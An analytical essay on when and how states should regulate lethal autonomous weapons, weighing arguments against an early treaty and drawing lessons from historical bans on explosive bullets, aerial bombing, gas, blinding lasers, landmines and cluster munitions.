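### Premise 1: nobody yet knows what the weapons will do

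It is hard to predict how a technology will be used before it is fielded, which is the information half of the Collingridge dilemma. Anderson and Waxman expected many of the first autonomous weapons to fight other machines or to operate where there are few civilians, such as under the sea. Responsible states would probably give early models crude fixed limits, such as holding fire or asking an operator whenever a person is within a set distance of the target. If the drafters of a treaty had in mind a robot that hunts people through a city, they might prohibit all of these more limited weapons too.

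An early rule can also cover too little. Maas (2019), in *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?*, warned that efforts focused narrowly on keeping meaningful human control over "killer robots" could be bypassed as military AI develops in other directions. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, gave an example of how this might happen in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020). He described a fighter pilot who sees the battle almost entirely through software that sorts and ranks sensor data. If the display warns that an enemy aircraft has locked on and is about to fire, practically every pilot will shoot. Requiring a person to approve each attack would change nothing here, even though the software has all but made the decision. Ford concluded that the judgement people exercise while developing and deploying a weapon may often matter more than their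 control over it at a given moment.

Regulators can also prepare for a weapon that never arrives. The CCW's first protocol bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. A commenter on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, claimed that nobody could make such a weapon and that the Americans agreed to the ban because they were not trying to. The claim is unsourced and therefore weak evidence, but if it is right, the ban wasted some diplomats' time and did little other harm. The loss is larger if the effort could have gone to a more pressing problem. Anderson (2017) asked why states were hurrying to regulate "merely hypothetical" autonomous weapons when they showed little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons, which existed, had been used and were spreading quickly.

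Supporters of early rules reply that a rule on human control does not have to predict the technology. A rule that a person must approve every attack on people applies to a quadcopter and to whatever replaces it. The United States gave a similar reason in 2024 for defining autonomous weapons by function, saying that advances in the field may make technical criteria obsolete. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who supports a ban, proposed in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Communications of the ACM) that states first agree on the principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. They could then add exceptions as the technology develops, with the burden of proof on whoever wants one.

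States can word a rule so that its scope does not depend on the technology, but they still need some idea of how the weapons will perform to know whether the rule will do more good than harm.

Governments also know more than they did when Anderson wrote. Many drones in Ukraine use terminal guidance for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), so there must by now be plenty of evidence on how it performs. There is much less evidence on weapons that choose human targets. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who saw no evidence in November 2026 that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use. But Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), spoke of growing reports that armed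 forces were already deploying autonomous weapons. Governments that wait will learn from such use only if somebody records and shares what the weapons did.

### Premise 2: autonomy may spare civilians

Soldiers kill the wrong people out of fear, panic and vengeance, and because they cannot see or think clearly enough in a fight. Anderson and Waxman point out that an army can accept losing a machine, which removes one pressure to shoot first. They thought that in some settings automated weapons might misidentify fewer targets, estimate civilian harm better and use less force. In their view, the laws of war exist to protect civilians and human virtue is only a means to that end, so people should use machines if they protect civilians more reliably. In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, they called it especially pernicious to ban research before anyone knows what benefits it might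 bring.

The American government has made the same argument. In March 2018 it gave the expert group a paper on the weapons' humanitarian benefits, according to its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020). By November 2026 it was also citing experience. Its working paper for the review conference argued that states' practice shows that weapons with appropriate autonomous functions can pose less risk to civilians than weapons without them, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026), which relayed a Newsweek report.

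That practice is a poor guide to weapons that choose people as targets, because most of it comes from missile defence and from guided weapons whose targets a person has picked. An accurate missile spares bystanders whether a person or a program picked its target. Autonomy in the strict sense would have to improve the choice of target, and there is little evidence that it would. Anderson and Waxman themselves wrote in 2013 that programmers were a long way from a system that could weigh proportionality among civilians. A Red Cross legal adviser said in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that present technology cannot read context as a person can, so it may well mistake a wounded or surrendering soldier for one who is still fighting.

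Casualty figures also do not settle whether automating weapons saves lives or leads to more deaths. Drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to a United Nations report cited by Mother Jones. The figure includes strikes by semi-autonomous drones but does not count them separately, so it cannot show the effect of automation.

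Ford thought that testing could show whether machines make correct operational decisions. If so, people who accept premise 2 have good reason to oppose a ban on research and testing, but much less reason to oppose a ban on using the weapons against people until the results are known.

### Premise 3: existing law already governs the weapons

International humanitarian law prohibits a weapon outright if nobody can aim it at a specific target, or if it inflicts unnecessary suffering on combatants. Anderson and Waxman argue that a weapon breaks neither rule merely by selecting its own targets. The law also restricts each use of a weapon through the rules on distinction and proportionality, so a weapon might be lawful against submarines but unlawful in a crowded street. A government lawyer would test the weapon to find out where the government's forces may use it.

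According to Ford, American reviewers consider how forces will deploy the weapon, the environment it is meant for, the tactics and procedures written for it, and the expected rules of engagement. If the weapon fails the review, the military redesigns it or does not deploy it. Ford knew of no persuasive evidence that reviews are inherently unable to deal with autonomous weapons. Anderson and Waxman note that Pentagon lawyers have rejected proposed weapons before, including blinding lasers in the 1990s. The World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018) adds that states which develop weapons responsibly already apply many controls to procurement and often have policies stricter than the law.

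But governments review their own weapons and rarely publish the results. The United States is not a party to the protocol that requires these reviews, although Anderson and Waxman think it very likely accepts the provisions as customary law. Ford conceded that states need to get better at reviews. He singled out China and Russia, the two governments he trusted least, though his remedy depends heavily on both.

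Anderson and Waxman's own worst case shows how an illegal weapon could be approved. They expected that someone would soon sell a weapon for use in towns that attacks whatever is firing, without regard for nearby civilians. They considered such a weapon illegal and much easier to build than a lawful one. The seller's government would review it, and perhaps the buyer's would too, but either might approve it. Other states could call its use unlawful afterwards.

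Software makes reviews harder still, because a weapon may change within months of its review. Wallach argues that every corrected error or added feature can change how a system behaves, and that no military can afford to keep retesting weapons it continually upgrades. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, he thinks retesting it is impossible.

A treaty would leave most of these weaknesses in place, since states would presumably keep testing their own weapons. But it would give all reviewers the same standard of human control to test against.

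### Premise 4: nobody can verify compliance

If a weapon has a radio link, inspectors would have to understand its software to know whether a person is in the loop. Ford thought it unworkable to have states submit the source code of all their weapons, as some had suggested, to an international body modelled on the nuclear or chemical weapons inspectorates. Like Altmann and Sauer, he expected states to withhold their code or change it after an inspection. He added that thieves or saboteurs might get at any code they submitted, and that a state could leave the weapon's software unchanged and have a second program elsewhere give the approval meant to come from a person.

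Wallach, who is on the other side of the debate, sees the same difficulty. The bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines could work without inspectors because outsiders can readily prove afterwards that someone used one. But autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to many weapons, and a state could easily hide its use. The wreckage from a drone strike may look the same whether a person or software chose the target.

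Ford therefore predicted that a ban would bind scrupulous governments and few others. Russia and Syria had used chemical weapons even though they belonged to a convention that does have inspectors. Public pressure would not help much, since it works on democracies but hardly at all on police states. He wrote that the rules would "work best where you needed them the least", and democracies might disarm while their rivals did not.

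This objection to a treaty is serious, but it is a poor argument for delay. Software will probably be no easier to inspect in ten years, so if Ford is right, states should never sign one. The objection also applies to the remedies he preferred, since nobody can verify another country's weapons review, and a government that would cheat on a treaty is unlikely to follow voluntary guidance. Ford's own example, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, also weakens his case, because the United States accepts its limits even though the convention has never had a verification protocol.

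Fear of falling behind rivals often goes with a belief that the weapons are inevitable. Anderson and Waxman wrote that weapons will inevitably become more automated because technology in general is becoming so, and that it is a dangerous mistake to believe the United States could have prevented this by abstaining. Writing on Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter replied that states do not always deploy weapons they can make. The Hague conference of 1899 banned expanding bullets before armies had used them widely, although British forces had fired them in colonial wars. In the 1990s states banned blinding lasers, even though the lasers were militarily useful and several states had invested in them.

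Commenters on her post were sceptical. One observed that the laser protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind, so governments gave up little by signing it. Another thought the comparison fails because autonomous weapons are so much more useful in combat. Lena Trabucco, who studies military AI and law at the University of Copenhagen, writes for the Hoover Institution that attempts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power.

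Carpenter is right that a weapon will not necessarily be deployed just because it is feasible, but her examples do not show that states would give up something they valued as highly as autonomous weapons. Trabucco's observation, if it holds, favours acting before armies come to depend on these weapons, and she concludes that the law will fall behind if states wait for a disaster. One can also accept that automation will keep increasing and still deny that armies must let machines choose which people to attack.

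### Anderson and Waxman's alternative

Anderson and Waxman base their proposal on the view that armies acquire autonomy gradually. They imagine a small armed robot scouting ahead of infantry in a town. The first version recognises enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. A later version attacks by itself unless the operator vetoes it. The next asks for permission only when it predicts civilian harm above a set level. If the enemy jams the radio link, the engineers may decide to remove it. These steps take the operator out of the loop, but none of them is an obvious occasion to call a treaty conference.

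Under one proposal, standards would develop at the same pace as the weapons, with the United States leading. The United States would insist that existing law and weapons reviews apply to every state's automated weapons, with special scrutiny for those that select and attack targets. It would also admit that autonomy raises new legal questions, and would present its own review procedures as work in progress, open to comment. Other states developing such weapons would describe their practice too. Officials would compare interpretations of the law and try to agree on ethical standards. The hope is that shared expectations would form over the years about how a lawful weapon must perform.

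National weapons reviews could create a shared standard without a treaty. Suppose American reviewers approve an armed robot only if it holds fire whenever it detects a person within fifty metres of its target, and the Pentagon publishes that condition. Allies that buy the robot adopt the rule with it. A rival manufacturer whose robot lacks the feature then has to explain why, and a buyer's lawyers may ask for it. If this happens often enough, fifty metres becomes the normal standard. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, has suggested a more formal route, in which the United States would lead the drafting of a manual on how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons.

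The plan still calls for an early start, because Anderson and Waxman wanted governments to act before designs and legal opinions became difficult to change. In a 2014 paper with Daniel Reisner, which the Heritage Foundation quotes, they saw a "probably short-lived" opportunity to develop rules before the weapons were fielded. The best-known academic opponents of a ban therefore agreed with the campaigners about timing, but disputed whether the rules should take the form of a treaty and how much they should forbid.

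Anderson and Waxman also rely on the process that worries Bode and Huelss, in which military practice gradually becomes the norm, but they want lawyers to guide it deliberately and partly in public. That requires armed forces to tell each other a good deal about their weapons, and Anderson and Waxman acknowledge that the United States would have to resist its own impulse towards secrecy.

The results so far are modest. Ford counted the expert group's eleven guiding principles of 2019 as real progress. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the American delegation suggested that the group keep cataloguing risks and ways to reduce them, and in 2023 the United States issued a declaration of non-binding best practices for military AI. None of this has produced an agreed answer to how much control is enough. In September 2026, American and Russian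 diplomats got requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation removed from a draft that was only advisory, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI, citing The Washington Post. If the report is accurate, the removal is hard to reconcile with a plan to build common standards through guidance. Human Rights Watch had already declared in its *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting* (2024) that the time for codes of conduct and other voluntary measures had passed.

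### Jenks and the scope of a ban

Chris Jenks, another American law professor, accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of inciting moral panic with visions of an indeterminate future in *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs* (2016). He argued that people are actually concerned about weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention, and that armed forces had used such weapons since 1980. The campaign had not been able to specify which of them its ban would include. According to *Moral Panic and Conceptual Paradoxes*, a University of Oxford notice for one of his talks, more than thirty militaries have used defensive systems of this kind against objects.

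Supporters of a ban replied in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that it makes no difference whether the weapons already exist, and noted that states had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since banning them. They added that they did not oppose defensive weapons. The mine example rebuts the claim that it is too late for a ban, but Jenks's complaint was about scope, and a campaign to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons" did need to explain to governments what would happen to their ship defences.

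The two-tier approach has since addressed much of that complaint. Jenks, though a critic of the campaign, proposed a moratorium on autonomous weapons designed primarily to kill people. The ICRC, a leading advocate of binding rules, now wants to ban nearly the same weapons, those triggered by the presence of a person. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) focuses instead on weapons that create new risks because they use modern AI. That would presumably exclude Phalanx, but also a crude drone that attacks anything warm.

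### Never bind, bind later, or bind only use

Opponents of an immediate comprehensive treaty often make the same arguments but want different things. Some want no binding rules, some want them later, and some would accept them now if they cover only how the weapons are used. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that a "ban or bust" debate hides such differences. He found that officials in various countries were weighing a range of options.

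In November 2026 the United States opposed setting binding rules at any stage, or came close to it. Its working paper of 4 November, summarised in Banner & Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. According to Actualno, the paper argued that existing law already applies and that no binding treaty is needed. Governments can adopt non-binding rules faster than a treaty and update them faster as the technology changes, and such rules avoid creating a separate legal regime for the states that ratify a treaty. Premises 3 and 4 support the American position, because neither gives any reason to expect a treaty to become more useful with time.

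"Bind later" rests mainly on premise 1. The State Department spokesman in 2023 justified it by pointing out that states disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. Ford had likewise written in 2020 that diplomacy takes time. Some of the governments that hold this view do eventually change their minds. France was on the list of states that called a treaty premature in 2020, and WGCU counted it in November 2026 among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. (Banner & Backbone points out that The Guardian put France among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement.)

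Blanchard reports that some officials see non-binding declarations and guidance as early steps towards law. But a government that wants no treaty can support the same documents as a substitute for one, and their wording alone does not show whether they will lead to a treaty or replace it.

Critics of "bind later" ask what event would end the wait. In 2023, the United States opposed a binding treaty partly because of disagreement about which weapons were at issue. The CCW's parties settled on a common description in September 2026, but two months later the United States still opposed a binding treaty. It may have had good reasons, including the lasting disagreement about what the problem is, but if a government says "not yet" without naming a condition, others have no commitment to hold it to. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*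 reports that Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, warned that the longer governments wait, the harder it will be to establish meaningful safeguards.

The length of the wait matters even on assumptions that favour waiting. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a harmful weapon does 4 units of harm a year and that mistakenly banning a useful one does 10 units of harm in total. States let their forces use the weapon for *T* years, after which they know for certain which kind it is. If it is harmful, they immediately adopt an effective rule, and there is no lasting damage. If *p* is the probability that the weapon is harmful, the expected harm is *p* × 4*T* from waiting and (1 − *p*) × 10 from an early rule. Waiting does less expected harm as long as *T* is below 2.5 × (1 − *p*) / *p* years.

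| Probability that the weapon is harmful | Longest wait that still costs less than an early rule |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5 years |
| 25% | 7.5 years |
| 50% | 2.5 years |
| 75% | 10 months |

On these numbers, waiting five years makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of harm below one in three. Any lasting damage, or any delay in agreeing on the rule afterwards, shortens every wait in the table. A government that is fairly confident in the weapons can defend a long wait, but it should be able to say roughly how long the wait would be.

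The remaining position is that states should accept binding legal limits now on using the weapons in attacks, but stay free to build, test and stockpile them. This addresses the worry in premise 2 about stopping research. It also weakens premise 4, since a state with the weapons in storage would not be defenceless if a rival cheated. The drawback is that armies could buy the weapons, train with them and reorganise around them, so that only the limits on use would restrain them when a war began.

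## What earlier weapons treaties show about timing

States have already tried most of these options on other weapons. They have banned some before any army fielded them, banned others after decades of use, and restricted only the use of others. Comparing the results gives some evidence on timing, though the cases are few and some rules that seemed to have failed later worked.

### Rules made early

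Renic and the political scientist Sarah Percy examine three early attempts to regulate weapons, covering explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers, in *A matter of time* (2025), an article in the journal International Affairs.

In 1863 the Russian military developed a bullet for blowing up ammunition, which exploded when it hit a hard surface. By 1867 it had a version that also exploded on hitting a person. Russia was willing to give up the new bullet if other states did the same, and in 1868 it called the conference that produced the St Petersburg Declaration. Nineteen states renounced explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, but only in wars among themselves. Britain had insisted on that condition, which left it free to use the bullets in colonial wars.

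Armies have since followed the purpose of the declaration but not its wording. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of why some weapons agreements last, that armed forces routinely use tracer rounds, small grenades and bullets that explode against vehicles, even though these weigh less than 400 grams and so fall under the ban. Bullets meant to explode inside the body have remained rare in war.

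In the 1890s Britain began making a bullet at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that expanded in the body without exploding. The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration banned only exploding bullets, so it did not cover this one. Critics in Parliament still asked in 1898 whether the bullet broke international law, and the government struggled to deny that it was ignoring the declaration's spirit. The Hague conference of 1899 banned expanding bullets, partly because they resembled explosive ones. Britain accepted the ban in 1907 because it was worried about its reputation.

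The same conference prohibited dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Balloons were inaccurate then, and delegates expected better, steerable ones soon. The ban had lapsed by the time a second conference renewed it in 1907. According to the law professor Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal. In November 1911, Italy carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane, in its war with the Ottoman Empire. A month into the First World War, a German airship attacking Liège missed its target and killed nine civilians, and by 1918 every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities. The second conference had also forbidden bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", but that rule was no more effective.

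Gas shells did not yet exist when the 1899 conference prohibited projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The American delegate, Admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody could yet prove them inhumane, and the United States did not join. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. When Britain and France protested, Germany correctly replied that the declaration's wording covered only projectiles, although German forces had already fired shells filled with irritants twice. Both sides soon turned to gas shells and had fired some 66 million by the end of the war.

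States banned the use of chemical weapons again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and this time the ban mostly held. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet they hardly used gas on the battlefield. Japan used some against China, which had none. The political scientist Richard Price partly credits the 1899 declaration, because it had brought gas under legal control before the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on experience. By 1939 governments knew that gas would bring retaliation without winning battles, which nobody had known in 1915. If they are right, the 1925 ban held largely because armies had learned from using gas what it could do.

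The laser campaign started in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers at an international conference of the Red Cross. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held expert meetings, and Human Rights Watch and organisations for the blind joined the campaign. In early 1995, advertisements appeared for two types of laser weapon that could blind people. Louise Doswald-Beck, who wrote an account of the negotiations, thought the advertisements ended the indifference of many ministries.

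The United States changed sides that year. The Defense Department cancelled its research programme shortly before the next meeting, and Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the department had prohibited the use of lasers to blind people. It later said the ban should not cover accidental injuries from lasers built for other purposes. In October 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol against laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The protocol entered into force in 1998, and Scharre and Lamberth report that no military has fielded such a weapon.

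This ban came before the weapons were fielded but well into their development. The US Army reportedly had at least ten laser weapon systems in development at the time, although Watts thinks militaries meant such systems mainly to disable optical sensors. The timing fits Renic's view in *New Blog post* that states have the best chance of controlling a weapon when they expect it to be battle-ready soon.

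### Rules made late

States banned anti-personnel mines more than a century after armies began laying them. Confederate soldiers adapted artillery shells to explode underfoot in the American Civil War, and armies laid hundreds of millions of mines in the Second World War. The CCW's 1980 protocol required armies to record their minefields and mostly keep mines away from towns. Many ignored it, and some laid mines to hurt civilians. One estimate for the mid-1990s was that more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. Watts warns that some counts of uncleared mines were far too high, but accepts that mines were killing or injuring more than 10,000 people a year.

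Only 14 states supported a ban when a CCW conference took up mines in 1995. Campaigners and sympathetic governments then pursued a ban outside the CCW. Canada hosted a meeting in 1996 and challenged those present to return the following year to sign a treaty. In 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids using, producing, stockpiling and transferring the mines. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States did not join.

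Cluster munitions followed a similar course. They scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. German and Soviet forces first used them widely in the Second World War. Sweden proposed a ban in 1974, after the United States had dropped hundreds of millions of bomblets on Southeast Asia. States did not agree on a ban until 2008, again outside the CCW, after Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 turned opinion against the weapons. By then Laos had lived with unexploded bombs for decades. It has reported that they make 37 per cent of its farmland unsafe.

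Drafting the cluster munitions convention so late had one advantage. By 2008 it was well known that much of the danger came from bomblets that failed to explode, so the drafters could exempt munitions that largely avoid the problem. A munition escapes the ban if it contains fewer than ten bomblets and each of them weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. The exemption also suited governments that wanted to keep weapons they already owned. Australia, for instance, made sure it could keep a particular artillery shell. The drafters thus accepted a bomblet's ability to find its own target as one of several safeguards for civilians, which makes it harder to cite the convention as a model for banning autonomous weapons.

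Both treaties lost support in 2025. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty, because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia, which had joined neither treaty. Russia's invasion of Ukraine would presumably have made its neighbours reconsider an early ban too, if it covered a weapon they thought they needed, so the withdrawals don't show that late bans are weaker than early ones. They do fit a finding by Scharre and Lamberth that armies show restraint in war mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. A state whose likely enemy already lays mines has little reason to fear that laying its own will provoke the enemy to do the same.

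### Acting before there are victims

Percy and Renic divide the pressures on weapons law into instrumental factors, which concern the military benefit states expect from a weapon, and normative factors, which concern moral objections to what it does to people. Before anyone has used the weapon, both depend on guesswork. This is Collingridge's information problem, which Renic applied to autonomous weapons in an earlier post published by the ICRC (2019).

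A state may support an early ban on a weapon out of self-interest if it expects its rivals to gain more from the weapon. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made the most progress in aeronautics, and they opposed renewing the 1899 ban on bombing from the air. Britain had refused to ratify the original ban, but now supported an extension because it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. Countries with expensive warships might similarly support a ban on autonomous weapons, since they have good reason to fear cheap swarms. The United States has not done so, and according to Percy and Renic it regards the technology as indispensable.

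Early campaigns face a normative difficulty because they have no victims to show. Campaigners usually rely on what Percy and Renic call shock, the public outrage at what a weapon has already done. Opponents of mines could introduce journalists to people who had lost their legs, but opponents of an unused weapon have to describe an injury nobody has suffered, which invites the reply that they are exaggerating. Mahan made that reply about gas in 1899, and Jenks's charge of moral panic is a modern version.

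Campaigners can get round the problem by comparing a new weapon to an older one that people already abhor. In 1994 the ICRC pamphlet *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?* reminded readers of the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Supporters of a ban on blinding lasers also pointed out that many countries still executed people but none blinded them as a punishment. The comparison with gas worked because the injury was the same. A campaign against autonomous weapons has no such obvious comparison, because the objection is to how the weapon selects its victims. The closest is probably the anti-personnel mine, which kills whoever sets it off.

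Percy and Renic's most ambitious claim is that an early rule can be valuable even if it fails. They propose judging a rule both by whether it controlled the weapon and by whether later law built on it. Their best evidence is the 1899 rule on expanding bullets, which an 1868 rule clearly helped to produce. When Britain objected in 1899, the president of the commission dealing with these bullets pointed to similar language that Britain had accepted in 1868.

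The evidence from bombing is weaker. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians, but governments never adopted them. The League of Nations nevertheless cited the rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in a case about the atomic bombs. In 1977 states finally agreed on detailed rules for air attacks on targets on land, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

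These rules came 78 years after the balloon ban, and bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in between. The sequence also does not prove that the failed rules were necessary. The idea of protecting civilians from bombardment was older than the balloon ban. The Union Army's code of 1863 told commanders to give warning before a bombardment where they could. After the Second World War, governments might well have written the 1977 rules even without the 1899 ban. If a failed rule counts as a success whenever a better one follows, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim. Percy and Renic do say that early regulation guarantees nothing and that conditions can get worse.

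They apply the claim to autonomous weapons with some pessimism, writing that the campaign for a pre-emptive ban appears to have failed now that Ukraine and others have begun fielding crude autonomous drones. But they think work done beforehand on definitions and meaningful human control could still help with a later treaty. The common description that the CCW's parties agreed on in September 2026 may prove to be an example, because negotiators of a binding rule would not have to start by arguing about what an autonomous weapon is.

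### Which weapons states agree to regulate

Percy and Renic treat timing as one influence among several. Watts surveyed attempts to regulate weapons, from poison to nuclear weapons, and found six characteristics of weapons that help explain why states accept limits on some and resist them on others: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety.

Effectiveness matters most. States rarely give up a weapon that wins battles or reaches enemies other weapons cannot. Flamethrowers, for example, can kill soldiers deep inside a bunker, and states have restricted incendiary weapons near civilians but have never banned them. Autonomous weapons offer similar access because they can attack where jamming has cut the radio link, which strongly suggests that states will resist a ban. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* observes that few states are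 prepared to prohibit capabilities they increasingly see as the future of warfare.

The record is mixed on whether novelty makes a weapon easier to regulate. Armed forces tend to accept a new weapon if it resembles a familiar one and distrust it if it doesn't. Campaigners talk about "killer robots", which sound unprecedented, but an officer is more likely to see a loitering munition as a missile that can wait before it strikes. Novelty therefore probably does little to help the case for regulation.

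Watts finds that states have been somewhat more willing to ban weapons they have not yet fielded. They resist bans on widely fielded weapons for a long time, though they sometimes accept limits on use. Many navies have used autonomous guns like Phalanx for decades, and Project Ploughshares notes that the technology is no longer confined to a handful of systems. Autonomous weapons that search for people are much rarer, so a ban on those has better prospects than a ban on autonomy in general.

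States are also more willing to regulate weapons whose wounds military surgeons cannot readily treat. For example, surgeons have to cut into a patient to look for fragments that X-rays cannot detect. But a grenade dropped by a drone leaves the same wound whether a person or a program selected the victim. This makes regulation of autonomous weapons less likely, and it makes the laser ban a less useful precedent.

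A disruptive weapon threatens those who hold power under the existing military order. They often try to ban such weapons and nearly always fail. In 1139 a church council under Pope Innocent II prohibited using crossbows against Christians, probably because a commoner with little training could kill an armoured knight with one. Crossbows were widely used by the end of the century. British efforts to get rid of submarines also failed. Cheap autonomous drones that can destroy tanks and warships look disruptive too, which again suggests they would be hard to ban.

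Notoriety is the criterion that most favours a ban. Public disgust, often built up by a patient campaign, can overcome the other obstacles. It did so for many states with mines, even though mines were useful and widely deployed. The campaign against "killer robots" is well organised and uses a memorable name, but it cannot point to thousands of known victims a year, as the mine campaign could.

The criteria suggest that states will resist a general ban on autonomous weapons. A ban limited to weapons that target people has better prospects, though its supporters would still have to overcome the military's interest in those weapons. Watts warns against applying the criteria mechanically, because politics, timing and even personalities can outweigh them. States may also refuse to ban a weapon but accept limits on how they use it.

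Scharre and Lamberth summarise a list of eight factors by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. It overlaps with the six criteria on military usefulness, suffering and public opinion, though she considers public opinion far from decisive. Unlike Watts, she deals specifically with bans, and she gives weight to things negotiators can change. In her view, a ban works better if it is narrow and clear about what it forbids, if an earlier treaty already covers similar ground, and if the states that make and use the weapon join.

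On these factors, a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence again does better than a ban on all autonomous weapons. It is narrower, and it has a precedent in the Mine Ban Treaty, which defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ICRC's proposed ban would extend much the same idea to weapons that move and search. But a ban of this kind does badly on the last factor, because several states that rejected the mine treaty are also leading developers of military AI.

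### What makes a rule hold

Because governments can sign a rule and then break it, Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful only if it restrains what states do. In their account, success depends on how much states want the restraint and whether it is practicable. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Even if they want to give it up, they need a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, the ability to keep to it in war, a way to see whether others are complying, and preferably few states whose agreement is essential.

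Scharre and Lamberth's account of timing shows both halves of the Collingridge dilemma. States that act early have less to give up, but they hesitate to renounce a weapon that might win wars. Scharre and Lamberth advise that an early rule should describe what a weapon is meant to do, because technical details soon go out of date. The 1868 limit of 400 grams no longer matches what armies consider acceptable, and Germany excused its use of gas canisters by pointing out that the 1899 declaration referred to projectiles. The laser protocol, by contrast, covers weapons designed to blind, whatever their wavelength or power. Late rules can be more detailed because the drafters know the weapon. The cluster munitions convention, for example, specifies weights and numbers of bomblets. For autonomous weapons, a rule against machines designed to attack people would probably stay relevant longer than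 one that mentioned neural networks or a minimum reaction speed.

Bans on weapons have also held better than limits on their use. Bans on gas, expanding bullets and blinding lasers have mostly held, at least since 1925. Rules that allowed a weapon against some targets but not others have mostly failed in war, including the limits on bombing, on submarine attacks against merchant ships, and on mines and incendiary weapons in the CCW's 1980 protocols. Once forces had the weapon and were trained to use it, they used it on prohibited targets too.

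This is uncomfortable for supporters of the two-tier approach, because its second tier consists of limits on use, the kind of rule that has done worst. States accept such limits on widely deployed weapons more readily than a ban, as Watts observed, but they may not obey them in combat. If the pattern applies here, each year of fielding makes an outright ban less likely and leaves states with the weaker option. Autonomous weapons may be a partial exception, because engineers can build a boundary or a time limit into the software, although an army under pressure could remove it.

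Scharre and Lamberth suggest another way around the verification problem, by regulating something outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. The United States and the Soviet Union did something comparable in 1987, when they banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles instead of trying to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But both sides in Ukraine now depend heavily on small armed drones, so a ban that might have been just difficult ten years ago would now require armies to give up one of their main weapons.

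They also conclude that an agreement's legal status seems to have little or no bearing on its success. States broke treaties on gas and bombing, while the Australia Group, an informal, non-binding arrangement set up in 1985 to restrict exports used in making chemical and biological weapons, has worked. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union built large numbers of neutron bombs, though they never agreed not to. This gives some support to the American preference for non-binding standards. However, the Australia Group restricts what its members sell in peacetime, which is much easier than holding back a weapon in war, and most of the bans on use that have lasted were treaties.

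### How much the cases can prove

Three cases are too few to show that early bans work. The ban on explosive bullets succeeded by most accounts, the laser ban has held so far, and the limits on bombing failed. If every weapons ban had an even chance of success regardless of timing, at least two out of three early bans would succeed half the time. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the cases as independent when later negotiators borrowed from earlier rules. According to the Oxford University notice, the wider research project behind Renic's work drew on six cases, which is better but still few.

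One can find more cases by looking beyond the three. The table adds some that Scharre and Lamberth and Watts discuss.

| Rule | State of the weapon at the time | What happened | A reason other than timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons of mass destruction in orbit (1967) | Technically possible, not deployed | Has held | Few states could put weapons there |
| No weapons of mass destruction on the seabed (1971) | Technically possible, not deployed | Has held | Few states could put weapons there |
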